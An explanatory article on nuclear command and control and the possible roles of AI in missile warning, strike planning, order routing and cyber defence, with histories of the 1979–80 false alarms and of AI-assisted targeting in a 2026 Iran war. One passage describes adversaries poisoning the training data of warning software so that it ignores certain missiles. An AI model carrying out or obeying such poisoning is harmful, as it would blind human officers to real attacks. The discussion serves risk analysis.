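# Artificial intelligence and nuclear command and control: human control of launch decisions and the training of officers

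## How nuclear weapons are commanded and where officers fit in

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communication links through which leaders receive warning of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders to their forces. Every nuclear-armed state has a version of it. The American system began in the 1950s with a line of radar stations that watched the Arctic for Soviet bombers, and with one of the first computer networks, which connected the warning posts to the air defences. It was then expanded piecemeal over decades, according to Cortino and Murphy (2026) in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. The system now has about 250 separate components on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*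 (2025). The Pentagon is replacing many of them, and Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, see this as an opportunity to bring artificial intelligence (AI) into warning, planning and communication.

Most of what the public knows about nuclear command systems concerns the United States, and even there the detailed procedures are secret. Public accounts are based on official handbooks, testimony to Congress and declassified papers.

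The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a statement of nuclear policy, lists five essential functions of nuclear command and control. Detection, warning and attack characterisation means noticing a launch and working out what is flying, where it came from and where it is heading. Adaptive nuclear planning means preparing strike options and revising them as a crisis develops. Decision-making conferencing connects the president and senior advisers on a secure line. The other two functions are receiving and executing presidential orders, and enabling the management and direction of the forces. A 2020 Pentagon handbook divides much the same work into situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management, and both lists are in use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general,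 applies the handbook's list to "NC2", the exercise of authority over the weapons, and uses "NC3" for the equipment, people and procedures that make it possible. Shanahan notes that other writers often do not distinguish between the two terms.

Nuclear command and control has to meet two requirements at once. Positive control is assurance that the forces can always use the weapons when the president properly orders it, and negative control is assurance that nobody can ever use them otherwise. Officials call the pair the always/never rule. The two requirements are in tension. A lock that stops a thief from using a weapon will also stop a crew whose code has failed to arrive, and a procedure quick enough to allow a launch before an incoming missile hits leaves less time to catch a mistake.

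### From detection to confirmed warning

Suppose Russia fires several missiles at the United States from silos. Within minutes of liftoff, American infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors and send the data to the ground. Software there checks the data for signs of a missile launch and raises an alert when a reading crosses a preset threshold. The first officers to act are the warning crews of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian organisation in Colorado. They have to judge whether the signal comes from a missile, how many missiles there are and where they are heading. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, points out that the crews must get this right before they report up the chain of command.

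The crews check satellite warnings against radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, two independent kinds of sensor, working on different physical principles, must confirm an attack warning. A natural oddity or technical fault that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor is unlikely to cause one in the other. For example, glare that looks hot to a satellite returns no radar echo. Confirmation takes time because the radars can detect missiles only once they have climbed into view.

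It is hard to tell from outside how strictly the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that no alert goes out until two independent systems have detected the threat, but Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, thinks satellite readings alone might be enough to wake the president. The two accounts are consistent if the rule limits only what officers may report as a confirmed attack and lets them start telephoning earlier, though neither source states this.

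Two false alarms shaped the present guidance. On 9 November 1979, screens at the Pentagon and three other command centres showed nearly 1,500 Soviet missiles on their way. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, and bomber crews ran to their aircraft. According to The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, NORAD officers discovered six minutes into the alert that someone had loaded a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack. A failed computer chip caused another false warning in 1980. According to Hays, the Department of Defense responded with guidance on using two information sources that rely on different physical principles. In the 1979 case, however, the missiles on the screens had not come from a sensor. A second kind of sensor guards against errors in the first, but it helps against errors in the computers that combine and display the readings only if an officer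 checks the sensors themselves.

### The conferences and the president

While the warning crews are still at work, staff at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon start a series of secure conference calls. A threat assessment conference reviews the early data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference follows to confirm the details and coordinate a response, and a final conference oversees the sending of any orders. The calls link the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior officer) and Strategic Command, the headquarters in Nebraska that runs the nuclear forces. Each call follows a script, which speeds up the briefing and ensures that somebody records and verifies the decisions. The command-centre officers and the commanders on the line must still judge for themselves whether the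 evidence justifies moving from one conference to the next, and in 1979 they stopped at the threat assessment conference.

The officers who assess an attack belong to a different organisation from those who would carry out the response. Hays writes that the United States kept these two roles apart during the Cold War partly to reduce the risk of an automatic or accidental launch.

There is little time for any of this. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and only minutes for some submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic missiles. In a separate paper on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service puts the flight time at around 30 minutes from Russian territory and perhaps half that from submarines close to the American coast. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that launching takes about two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve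 for those on submarines, which leaves at most 28 and 18 minutes, respectively, for everything that comes before. Some analysts estimate that, after the warning crews and the conference have done their work, the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose.

Only the US president can order the use of nuclear weapons. This authority comes with the constitutional role of commander in chief, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule an order. Senior officers advise the president. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman is in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command, and that he would help to authenticate an order and make sure the president was fully informed. Beyond giving advice, officers can influence the decision only on legal grounds. They must obey lawful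 orders from a competent authority, and a nuclear strike has to meet the law of armed conflict's tests of necessity, proportionality and distinction between military and civilian targets. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

Military planners shape the decision long before a crisis. Strategic Command works with the secretary of defense and the Joint Staff to prepare strike options in advance, and it can draw up new ones for unforeseen events (Harvey, 2024, *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*). A president with days to decide can ask for a different option, but one with only eight minutes will probably choose from those already prepared. When time is short, the planners' earlier judgments about which targets to group together and how limited the smaller options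 should be therefore have considerable influence on the decision.

A military aide stays close to the president at all times and carries a satchel, the "football", with the war plans and secure communications. The president carries a card, the "biscuit", with personal identification codes. The aide has no say in whether to strike; the job is to be present with the right equipment when it is needed. This arrangement has failed at least once. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, he was separated from both the aide and the card, which was in his trousers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*.

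The Federation of American Scientists cites a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans were uneasy about the president's sole authority. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, wanted to guard against a president who starts a nuclear war without apparent cause, and also against a procedure that hurries a president into retaliation. Some analysts would give up the option of launching before the enemy's warheads land, so that the president has to wait for better information. Defenders of prompt launch reply that the president is already free to wait, and that no adviser is likely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. The disagreement depends largely on whether a president could really choose to wait under such time pressure. Submarines at sea might well survive a first strike and allow a later response, but the command system might not survive,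 which is a reason to launch sooner. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would retaliate on warning, after the first detonations or after riding out the whole attack.

Not every nuclear decision would have to be made quickly. Shanahan notes that leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate if a conventional war were going badly. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its leaders might be deciding whether to launch a nuclear attack when no missiles were in the air.

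### From the order to the launch crews

A president who decides to strike reads codes from a card to officers at the Pentagon to confirm his or her identity. This step does not give the officers authority to judge whether the order is wise.

Staff at the National Military Command Center, working with Strategic Command, then turn the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code that tells the forces what to do. They send it by several routes at once, including ultra-high-frequency radio and hardened satellites. Missile submarines stay submerged, so aircraft with long trailing antennas relay the message to them at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater. If an attack has disabled the ground command centres, a general or admiral aboard an airborne command post, with a battle staff of about twenty, can direct nuclear operations under procedures that remain classified.

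The message finally reaches the launch crews. For land-based missiles, these are a few officers in an underground control centre that oversees ten missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safing Nuclear Missiles*. The crew check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Under the two-person rule, two authorised people must independently confirm the order and both take part in carrying it out. The military divides critical information between them so that neither can complete the procedure alone. Most American weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming them without the right code. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, although bombers can still turn back.

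The crews judge whether the message is genuine and whether they have followed the procedure correctly, but they have very little means of telling whether the attack that prompted the order is real. Discretion in the American system is therefore widest near the start, among the people who interpret warnings, write plans and advise, and by design almost none is left when an order reaches the missile fields. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debating the decision.

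### Other nuclear-armed states

According to Saltini and colleagues, Russia's system resembles the American one in scale and age, with hundreds of ground, space and airborne elements under a single decision-maker. China's system is much simpler and has little Cold War hardware to work around, which may let it adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan assign the launch decision to collective bodies. India's Nuclear Command Authority has a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, and an Executive Council that supports it. Pakistan's prime minister leads its National Command Authority, and the Strategic Plans Division manages nuclear matters. Both countries have few command hubs and keep them close to the political centre, and analysts worry that losing one site could disable the whole system.

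Britain places more responsibility on individual naval officers. Each prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the captains of the Trident submarines, with instructions to follow if all communication with home ceases. Before opening one, a captain would have to conclude that nobody was left to give orders. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

### Kinds of software

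Officers at nearly every point in the sequence already work with computers, and people use the term AI for several different kinds of software. In rule-based automation, programmers write the rules, and the same input always gives the same output. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) explains that missile-warning software has long worked this way, identifying a launch and a trajectory from sensor data, which human operators then validate. In machine learning, an algorithm finds patterns in example data instead of following written rules. Its most powerful form, deep learning, uses neural networks with many layers and is good at recognising objects in images or signals in noise. A large language model is a deep-learning system trained on enormous quantities of text to produce text, such as a summary, an answer or a plan. Nuclear planners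 have historically preferred software whose reasoning they can follow and verify, which favours rule-based systems.

Any of these techniques can be used in a decision-support system, which is software that sorts information or recommends options while a person makes the decision. A simple example is a program that calculates where and when each incoming missile will land. A person can be present without having real control. Such software can affect the outcome most where officers have the most discretion, which is in warning, planning and advice. A crew comparing two codes has little use for a recommendation. Language models can also matter when they are used outside the command system. Shanahan is concerned that analysts elsewhere in government may use one for an ordinary assessment, which is then used in nuclear planning with no mention of the model.

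## Uses of AI inside nuclear command and control

Outsiders know little about which AI tools governments use in nuclear command and control. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular task of this kind. That slightly overstates the secrecy in the United States, where officers have described a few tools and many plans. The plans range from sorting radar data to predicting when a part will break, and an error would be far more serious in some of these uses than in others.

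### Warning

Fusion software combines readings from many sensors into one picture of what is in the air or in space. NORAD already has such a tool, Pathfinder, which draws on more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Mishra and Reiner report that these data used to sit in separate systems and that operators can now assess threats faster. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for more ambitious software in a call titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The software would take in live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and produce displays for operators and a data stream to drive automated command-and-control software. DIU wants new data on the screen within five seconds, with confidence scores and a record of where the data came from. Peck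 (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, presents this as a tool for missile defence, but NORAD's warning crews have much the same problem.

Nobody has fired a nuclear missile at the United States, so developers have to train warning software on test launches, conventional missiles and simulations. The software may misread an attack that looks unlike its training examples. An enemy could also tamper with those examples so that the software learns to ignore a certain kind of missile, a tactic called data poisoning. Hays lists poisoning and deception among the new vulnerabilities that AI creates.

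The crew would notice such an error only if they could still see the separate radar and satellite readings and had time to compare them. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command as saying that with corrupted data there is no way of knowing whether the output is right, so a human must stay in the loop to check. It is hard to see how a person could do this, because DIU expects bursts of up to about five gigabytes of data a minute, far more than anyone can inspect.

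A related use is telling missiles from clutter. The software judges whether a single object is a missile from its track or heat signature. This is needed because a satellite sensitive enough to catch every launch also reacts to other sources of heat. In their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine conferences among the command posts that were prompted by natural phenomena or changes to the sensors between January 1979 and June 1980. Officers held another 147 conferences over detections that might have threatened North America.

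In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes this software and two similar ideas: comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and looking for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest a fault.

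A filter of this kind can pass a false track, which the crew will then investigate. It can also discard a real missile of an unfamiliar type, or wrongly attribute the signal to a faulty sensor. Crews are much less likely to notice this second kind of error, because nothing may appear on the screen. Even a perfect filter would leave the hardest judgment, about the other side's intent, to people. In March 1980 a Soviet submarine fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one of them seemed at first to be heading towards the United States. The sensors had detected a real missile, but the officers still needed to know why the Soviet navy had fired it.

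### Planning and communications

Planning software would use the state of the forces, possible targets and the president's aims to generate strike options. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that he would much rather promise options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours if a president asked for something new. Hays suggests that such tools could also simulate an adversary's reactions and identify options that staff had missed.

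These outputs differ in how far anyone can check them. Lin thinks AI is better suited to optimisation, such as finding a cruise missile's best flight path, than to recommending a course of action, which depends on judging intent. A planner can test a flight path against known terrain and defences, but no record exists against which to test a forecast of how Russia's leaders would respond to a limited strike. Language models add the risk of fabrication, since they can state an invented fact about an enemy deployment as fluently as a true one. Planners with weeks to work would probably catch it, whereas officers on a conference call with eight minutes left might not. (How such models behave in simulated crises is a separate matter, with its own experiments.)

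After a first strike, software could combine satellite, radar and signals data to estimate which forces and communications links had survived. But many of its sensors might no longer work, and officers would have few other ways to check the estimate.

Communications software would choose the route an order takes, based on the condition of each link, including signs of jamming or intrusion. Neuman argued that a human operator cannot work out the safest route when signals are going in a hundred directions and some of them are compromised. The launch crews' code checks would expose a forged or garbled order, but an order that never arrived would be harder to notice because the crew would not know that anyone had sent it. Hays is also concerned that software reconfiguring the network might leave out senior people who should be on the line. Authority would then shift to whoever was still connected,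 without anyone having decided that it should.

### Cyber defence and maintenance

Cyber-defence software monitors network traffic for signs of an intruder and issues alerts, or isolates a machine and restores a connection on its own. Its advantage is speed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has been developing autonomous agents for this purpose. If the software wrongly shuts down a healthy link, operators will soon notice the loss, though in a crisis they may mistake it for the start of an attack. An intruder that the software misses can stay hidden for a long time.

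Maintenance software uses past failure records and equipment readings to forecast which part will fail next. A bad forecast leads to a wasted part or an unexpected breakdown, which technicians discover during routine work. They can use the result to improve later forecasts, which nobody can do with software that predicts nuclear attacks.

### Hays's risk classes

Hays sorts uses like these into three classes according to the harm they could do.

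| Class | Harm | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | Catastrophic or irreversible strategic consequences | Carrying out a strike without human authorisation or veto; threat assessment and launch-on-warning decisions driven by opaque or unverified models; crisis advice that people treat as authoritative under time pressure; spoofing detection with automatic retaliation |
| Medium | Worse decisions, more errors or instability | Rerouting that bypasses decision-makers; help with targeting or force allocation; automatic routing of messages; sorting what leaders see in a command centre |
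| Low | Little direct strategic effect | Monitoring forces, sensors and links; predicting maintenance; flagging anomalies in equipment; simulating adversaries in training |

The classes are useful because they separate uses that arguments about "AI in nuclear command" often treat as one thing. They are harder to apply in practice, because a high-risk decision can depend on the output of a low-risk tool. Hays puts the monitoring of early-warning sensors in the low-risk class, which seems right when the software is used to schedule repairs. But during an alert, the same software might flag the radar contradicting the satellite as faulty, which would directly affect the crew's decision whether to report an attack.

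### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

In November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a complete and coherent attack because a training tape designed to simulate one had got into the live system. Accounts differ slightly on how this happened. Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes it to a technician's mistake, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* points to routine testing of an overworked system. Officers bypassed the computer to check the warning and exposed the error. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, neither the radars nor the satellites showed any sign of an attack. Tension with Moscow was also low, and some people doubted the warning from the start.

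Lin argues that an AI that integrated all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, since a realistic tape produces the same readings as a real attack. That holds if the AI gets its data from the computer running the tape. Software with its own connection to the radars could have spotted the mismatch between the tape and the radar data, but so could a simple rule that compared the two. NORAD responded by building a software testing site separate from the live system.

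The June 1980 alarm was more confusing. At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles on their way. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and the duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. Some time later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

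Within minutes, all the command posts decided that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and the posts were seeing different data. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warning came back. Some bomber crews started their engines again, according to a White House memo of that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The cause was a chip in the device that packaged NORAD's results into messages. NORAD constantly sent test messages over the lines with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The chip was randomly changing some zeros to twos. Congress's auditors testified about the fault, putting the price of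 the chip at 46 cents and the cost of fixing it, the test procedures and the facilities at over $16 million (GAO, 1985).

AI inside NORAD would have made no difference in 1980, because NORAD's analysis was correct and the error occurred afterwards. Software at Strategic Air Command might have flagged the strange numbers, as the officers did. The repairs were plain engineering. NORAD stopped using test messages that looked like attack reports and gave its staff a display showing what they were transmitting. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to check NORAD's data against data straight from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

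*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the State Department, cites the analyst Jaganath Sankaran's idea of using software to make the case, when everybody fears an attack, that none is under way. To help in a false alarm like the one in 1979, the software would need evidence that had not passed through the computer raising the alarm. It would also need to be right when an attack was real, which is as hard to establish as the reliability of any other warning software.

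Accounts differ on how close these alarms came to disaster. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the 1980 incidents had not brought the country close to nuclear war, and Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter in a memo quoted by Time that nobody would take irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) said that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. Both judgments can be right, because officers were far from recommending a launch, but the Soviet Union might have seen bombers with their engines running and responded.

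### Why two alarms must be independent

In both cases officers relied on evidence that the fault had not affected. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a real attack occurs in one of every 1,000,000 warning periods, and that each sensor detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 periods without an attack.

When one sensor sounds, the chance that the attack is real is the share of all alarms that come from attacks:

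(0.999 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent.

About 99 in 100 alarms from a very accurate sensor are false, because attacks are much rarer than the sensor's mistakes. The following table gives the counts for 10 billion warning periods, of which 10,000 contain an attack.

| What the crew see | Alarms in real attacks | False alarms | Chance of a real attack |
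|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor sounds | 9,990 | about 1,000,000 | about 1% |
| Two independent sensors sound | about 9,980 | about 100 | about 99% |
| Both sound, but the second gives a false alarm half the times the first does | about 9,980 | about 500,000 | about 2% |

The second sensor is valuable because it hardly ever makes a mistake at the same time as the first. If it repeats half of the first sensor's false alarms, it loses nearly all of that value. Even if it repeated just one in a hundred, two alarms together would mean only about a 50 per cent chance of an attack.

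Software can cause sensors that have nothing physical in common to produce the same error. If the same learned model interprets both satellite and radar readings, or if developers trained two models on the same flawed simulations, one mistake can produce both alarms. The second alarm would then give the crew little additional evidence of an attack. In 1979 four command centres showed the same false attack, and their agreement proved nothing because all four were displaying the output of one computer.

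The 1980 system had some protection against this. Data from the satellites and one type of radar went straight to each command post, which could compare its own calculation with NORAD's. Running the same AI model at NORAD and the command posts would weaken that comparison. Fusion software can still be useful if crews also get separately processed radar and satellite warnings and do not count the software's output as further confirmation.

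The example also shows why political circumstances matter. If officers put the chance of an attack at one in 1,000, as they might in a severe crisis, a single alarm implies a probability of about 91 per cent, even though the sensor is no more accurate than before. Officers readily doubted the warning in 1979, but they would find it much harder to keep doubting one in the middle of a war.

### Certifying learned software

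Before the military relies on a component for nuclear operations, someone has to show that it will behave as required. Engineers can trace the written rules of conventional software, but Lin explains that the "rules" of an advanced machine-learning system lie in a vast set of numbers, which people generally cannot use to explain why the system reached a conclusion. Examiners therefore have to rely mostly on testing.

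Testing works poorly for rare events. A warning system that misses one attack in 1,000 on average would still detect every attack in a test of 1,000 simulations more than a third of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the system detects at least 99.9 per cent of attacks, examiners would need about 3,000 trials without a miss. They can run that many simulations, but the results apply to real attacks only to the extent that the simulations resemble them.

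Independence is even harder to demonstrate. In the invented example, two independent sensors give a false alarm together once in 100 million periods. Confirming that rate by observation, with the same confidence, would take about 300 million periods without a joint false alarm, or more than 5,000 years if each period lasted ten minutes. Designers have to build independence in from the start, with separate software, training data and development teams, because they have no feasible way to test whether they have achieved it.

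Adversaries also look for inputs that examiners did not test. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme aims to certify how learning systems behave in hostile or unfamiliar conditions, and Hays treats such certification as a precondition for trusting them in nuclear roles. He also wants independent audits and attacks by friendly "red teams", and warns that company secrecy and excessive classification hinder this scrutiny. Certification may also soon be out of date. Mishra and Reiner note that narrow AI systems often need retraining when their environment changes, and a retrained model is in effect a new one. DIU wants its threat software to update its models of weapons' performance continuously, so the software would change while examiners were still certifying it.

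### What is in use and how far to go

The American system has long used simple automation. Mishra and Reiner list Pathfinder and predictive maintenance among the newer tools that already support the system. Northrop's tracking software was in development when last described, and the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missiles in clutter. DIU's fusion engine was still only a request to industry in September 2026. As far as the public record shows, tools to produce strike options rapidly and route launch orders automatically are still only things that officers want.

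Strategic Command's public statements have become more enthusiastic. Cotton told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and keep humans in the loop for all actions critical to a presidential decision. He also said the command needed data scientists, which suggests that much of the work lay ahead. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed AI among the Pentagon's modernisation efforts at the command's 2026 symposium, but Correll did not describe a nuclear use.

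Scharre and Depp (2026) judge in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although some projects continue, such as cyber defence for nuclear command. Hays adds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command and control.

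There is less evidence about other countries. McDonnell and colleagues found that Russia was developing AI for early warning, command systems and air and missile defence, partly because it feared that better American weapons would threaten its ability to retaliate. Russian military writers insist on keeping humans in the loop and worry about design errors and enemy interference. China's 2017 AI plan calls for rapid adoption across national defence, which is weak evidence about its nuclear forces. McDonnell and colleagues did not examine the remaining nuclear-armed states in any depth.

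Officers who favour adopting AI argue that there is already more data than their staff can handle. Cotton spoke of terabytes that would otherwise "hit the floor", and Neuman said that without AI "we're going to lose". McDonnell and colleagues suggest that AI could also improve safety if earlier warning and faster transmission of orders give leaders more time to decide.

Lin accepts that AI can help and asks where its benefits justify the risk. He offers six conditions that make a use safer:

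- mistakes have minor consequences
- commercial users are pursuing something similar
- people have time to review the output
- they can check it against a clear truth
- the rest of the system works without it
- there is a way to contain the worst failures

Lin does not combine these criteria into a score, since they measure different things, but the more of them a use meets, the stronger the case for it. Predictive maintenance meets nearly all of them. Software that flags possible problems in the records of people who handle nuclear weapons, which Lin suggests as a way to strengthen human control, meets most of them. Judging whether an attack is under way, the task where officers most want speed, fails the criteria on consequences and review time, and usually the one on truth.

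Much of the disagreement is therefore about how people would use the minutes that AI saves. The extra time reduces the danger if the president can spend it questioning the warning, but not if commanders come to expect a quicker response or crews act sooner on false information. For this reason, Hays would put resilience ahead of speed. Lin points out that the danger also depends on the weapons. A country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would have less reason to launch on warning, so a mistaken warning, whether from a person or a program, would be less likely to start a war.

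## How AI in conventional forces can raise or lower nuclear risk

Even if governments kept AI out of nuclear command entirely, it would still affect nuclear crises, because a crisis may well grow out of a conventional war in which both sides use it. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2025) distinguishes three ways a conventional conflict can turn nuclear. Leaders may escalate deliberately, for instance because they are losing or expect an attack on their own nuclear weapons. They may cross an opponent's nuclear threshold without expecting to. Or someone may launch by mistake or without authority.

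SIPRI calls the effect of non-nuclear AI on these dangers "relatively underexplored". Some early steps towards escalation have occurred in recent wars, but none of those wars has led to nuclear use, so the last step in each argument below is a forecast.

### Faster targeting

To attack a target, military staff have to find it, confirm what it is, choose a weapon, order the strike and check the result. Software that shortens these steps lets an army strike many more targets in a day. The enemy then loses forces and perhaps leaders faster, and has less time to decide whether to negotiate, hold out or escalate. Diplomacy does not speed up, so if a proposal takes a day to pass through an intermediary, the military situation may have changed completely before the answer comes back.

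The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the clearest case of such speed on a large scale. In the first 24 hours, the United States used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built mainly by the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, that was ten times what had been possible before Maven. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the total reached 13,000 within a month, an average of a little over 400 a day after the first day.

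Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. The program then ranks the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and the user can order the attack from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a famously efficient Iraq war targeting cell that had used more than 2,000. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven in that war to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

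Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven, contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

In principle, Maven could give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, who first directed the project, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, says that commanders use such systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that the time to review each one is "exceedingly small". The pace of targeting did not end the war quickly either. By July the American commander had reportedly told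 Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list, but the fighting was still going on in late November.

Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the war cannot show how a nuclear-armed enemy would respond. However, the first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. A similar attack on a nuclear-armed state could kill those with the authority to order a launch, and if they feared this, they would have a reason to delegate that authority in advance.

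The main objection is that people set the pace of a war, since a commander can pause the bombing while the software keeps running. A quick victory might also end a war before anyone considers nuclear weapons, but this argument is weak when the enemy has them, because a government that is rapidly losing a conventional war has one of the strongest motives to use them. The risk also depends on how the enemy keeps its weapons. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes, whereas SIPRI notes that China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which slows a launch and leaves more time to discover a mistake.

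### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The operation was conventional and did not involve nuclear command. O'Connor reports 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reports at least 175.

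The school shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. The school's site had once been part of the military compound, and American databases still listed it that way. Satellite images taken years earlier showed walls between the school and the compound, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database, according to a Bloomberg investigation based on officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry and summarised in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that one analyst's note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected. Sources told CNN that officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency",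 according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times that they thought the error was a common human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error. Officials cited by Bloomberg in September listed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI among the failures. EconoTimes says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

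These accounts can be reconciled. People left the database out of date, and an old record can cause a wrongful strike without any AI. It is still unclear whether the pace of the campaign, or trust in the software, removed a check that would have caught the mistake. Knowing that a person made the final decision does not settle this, because that person may have looked at the target only very briefly before approving it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI that simply copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

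The Pentagon's findings might resolve the question, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that the inquiry had been with a military command for months while leaders delayed ordering a standard intelligence review. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence already shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

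A database that fails to record a new school could also fail to record that an enemy has moved nuclear warheads or a nuclear command post to a conventional base. An attacker going through one target every minute or two could strike such a base without anyone checking what else was there.

### Entanglement

Conventional and nuclear forces often use the same sensors, networks and bases, an overlap strategists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect conventional as well as nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system fires short-range missiles with either kind of warhead. If one side disables a satellite to weaken the enemy's conventional missile defences, the enemy also loses part of its nuclear warning. It cannot tell which loss the attacker intended, and may prepare to launch while it still can. SIPRI argues that AI increases this danger if it leads either side to think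 such attacks are more likely to work.

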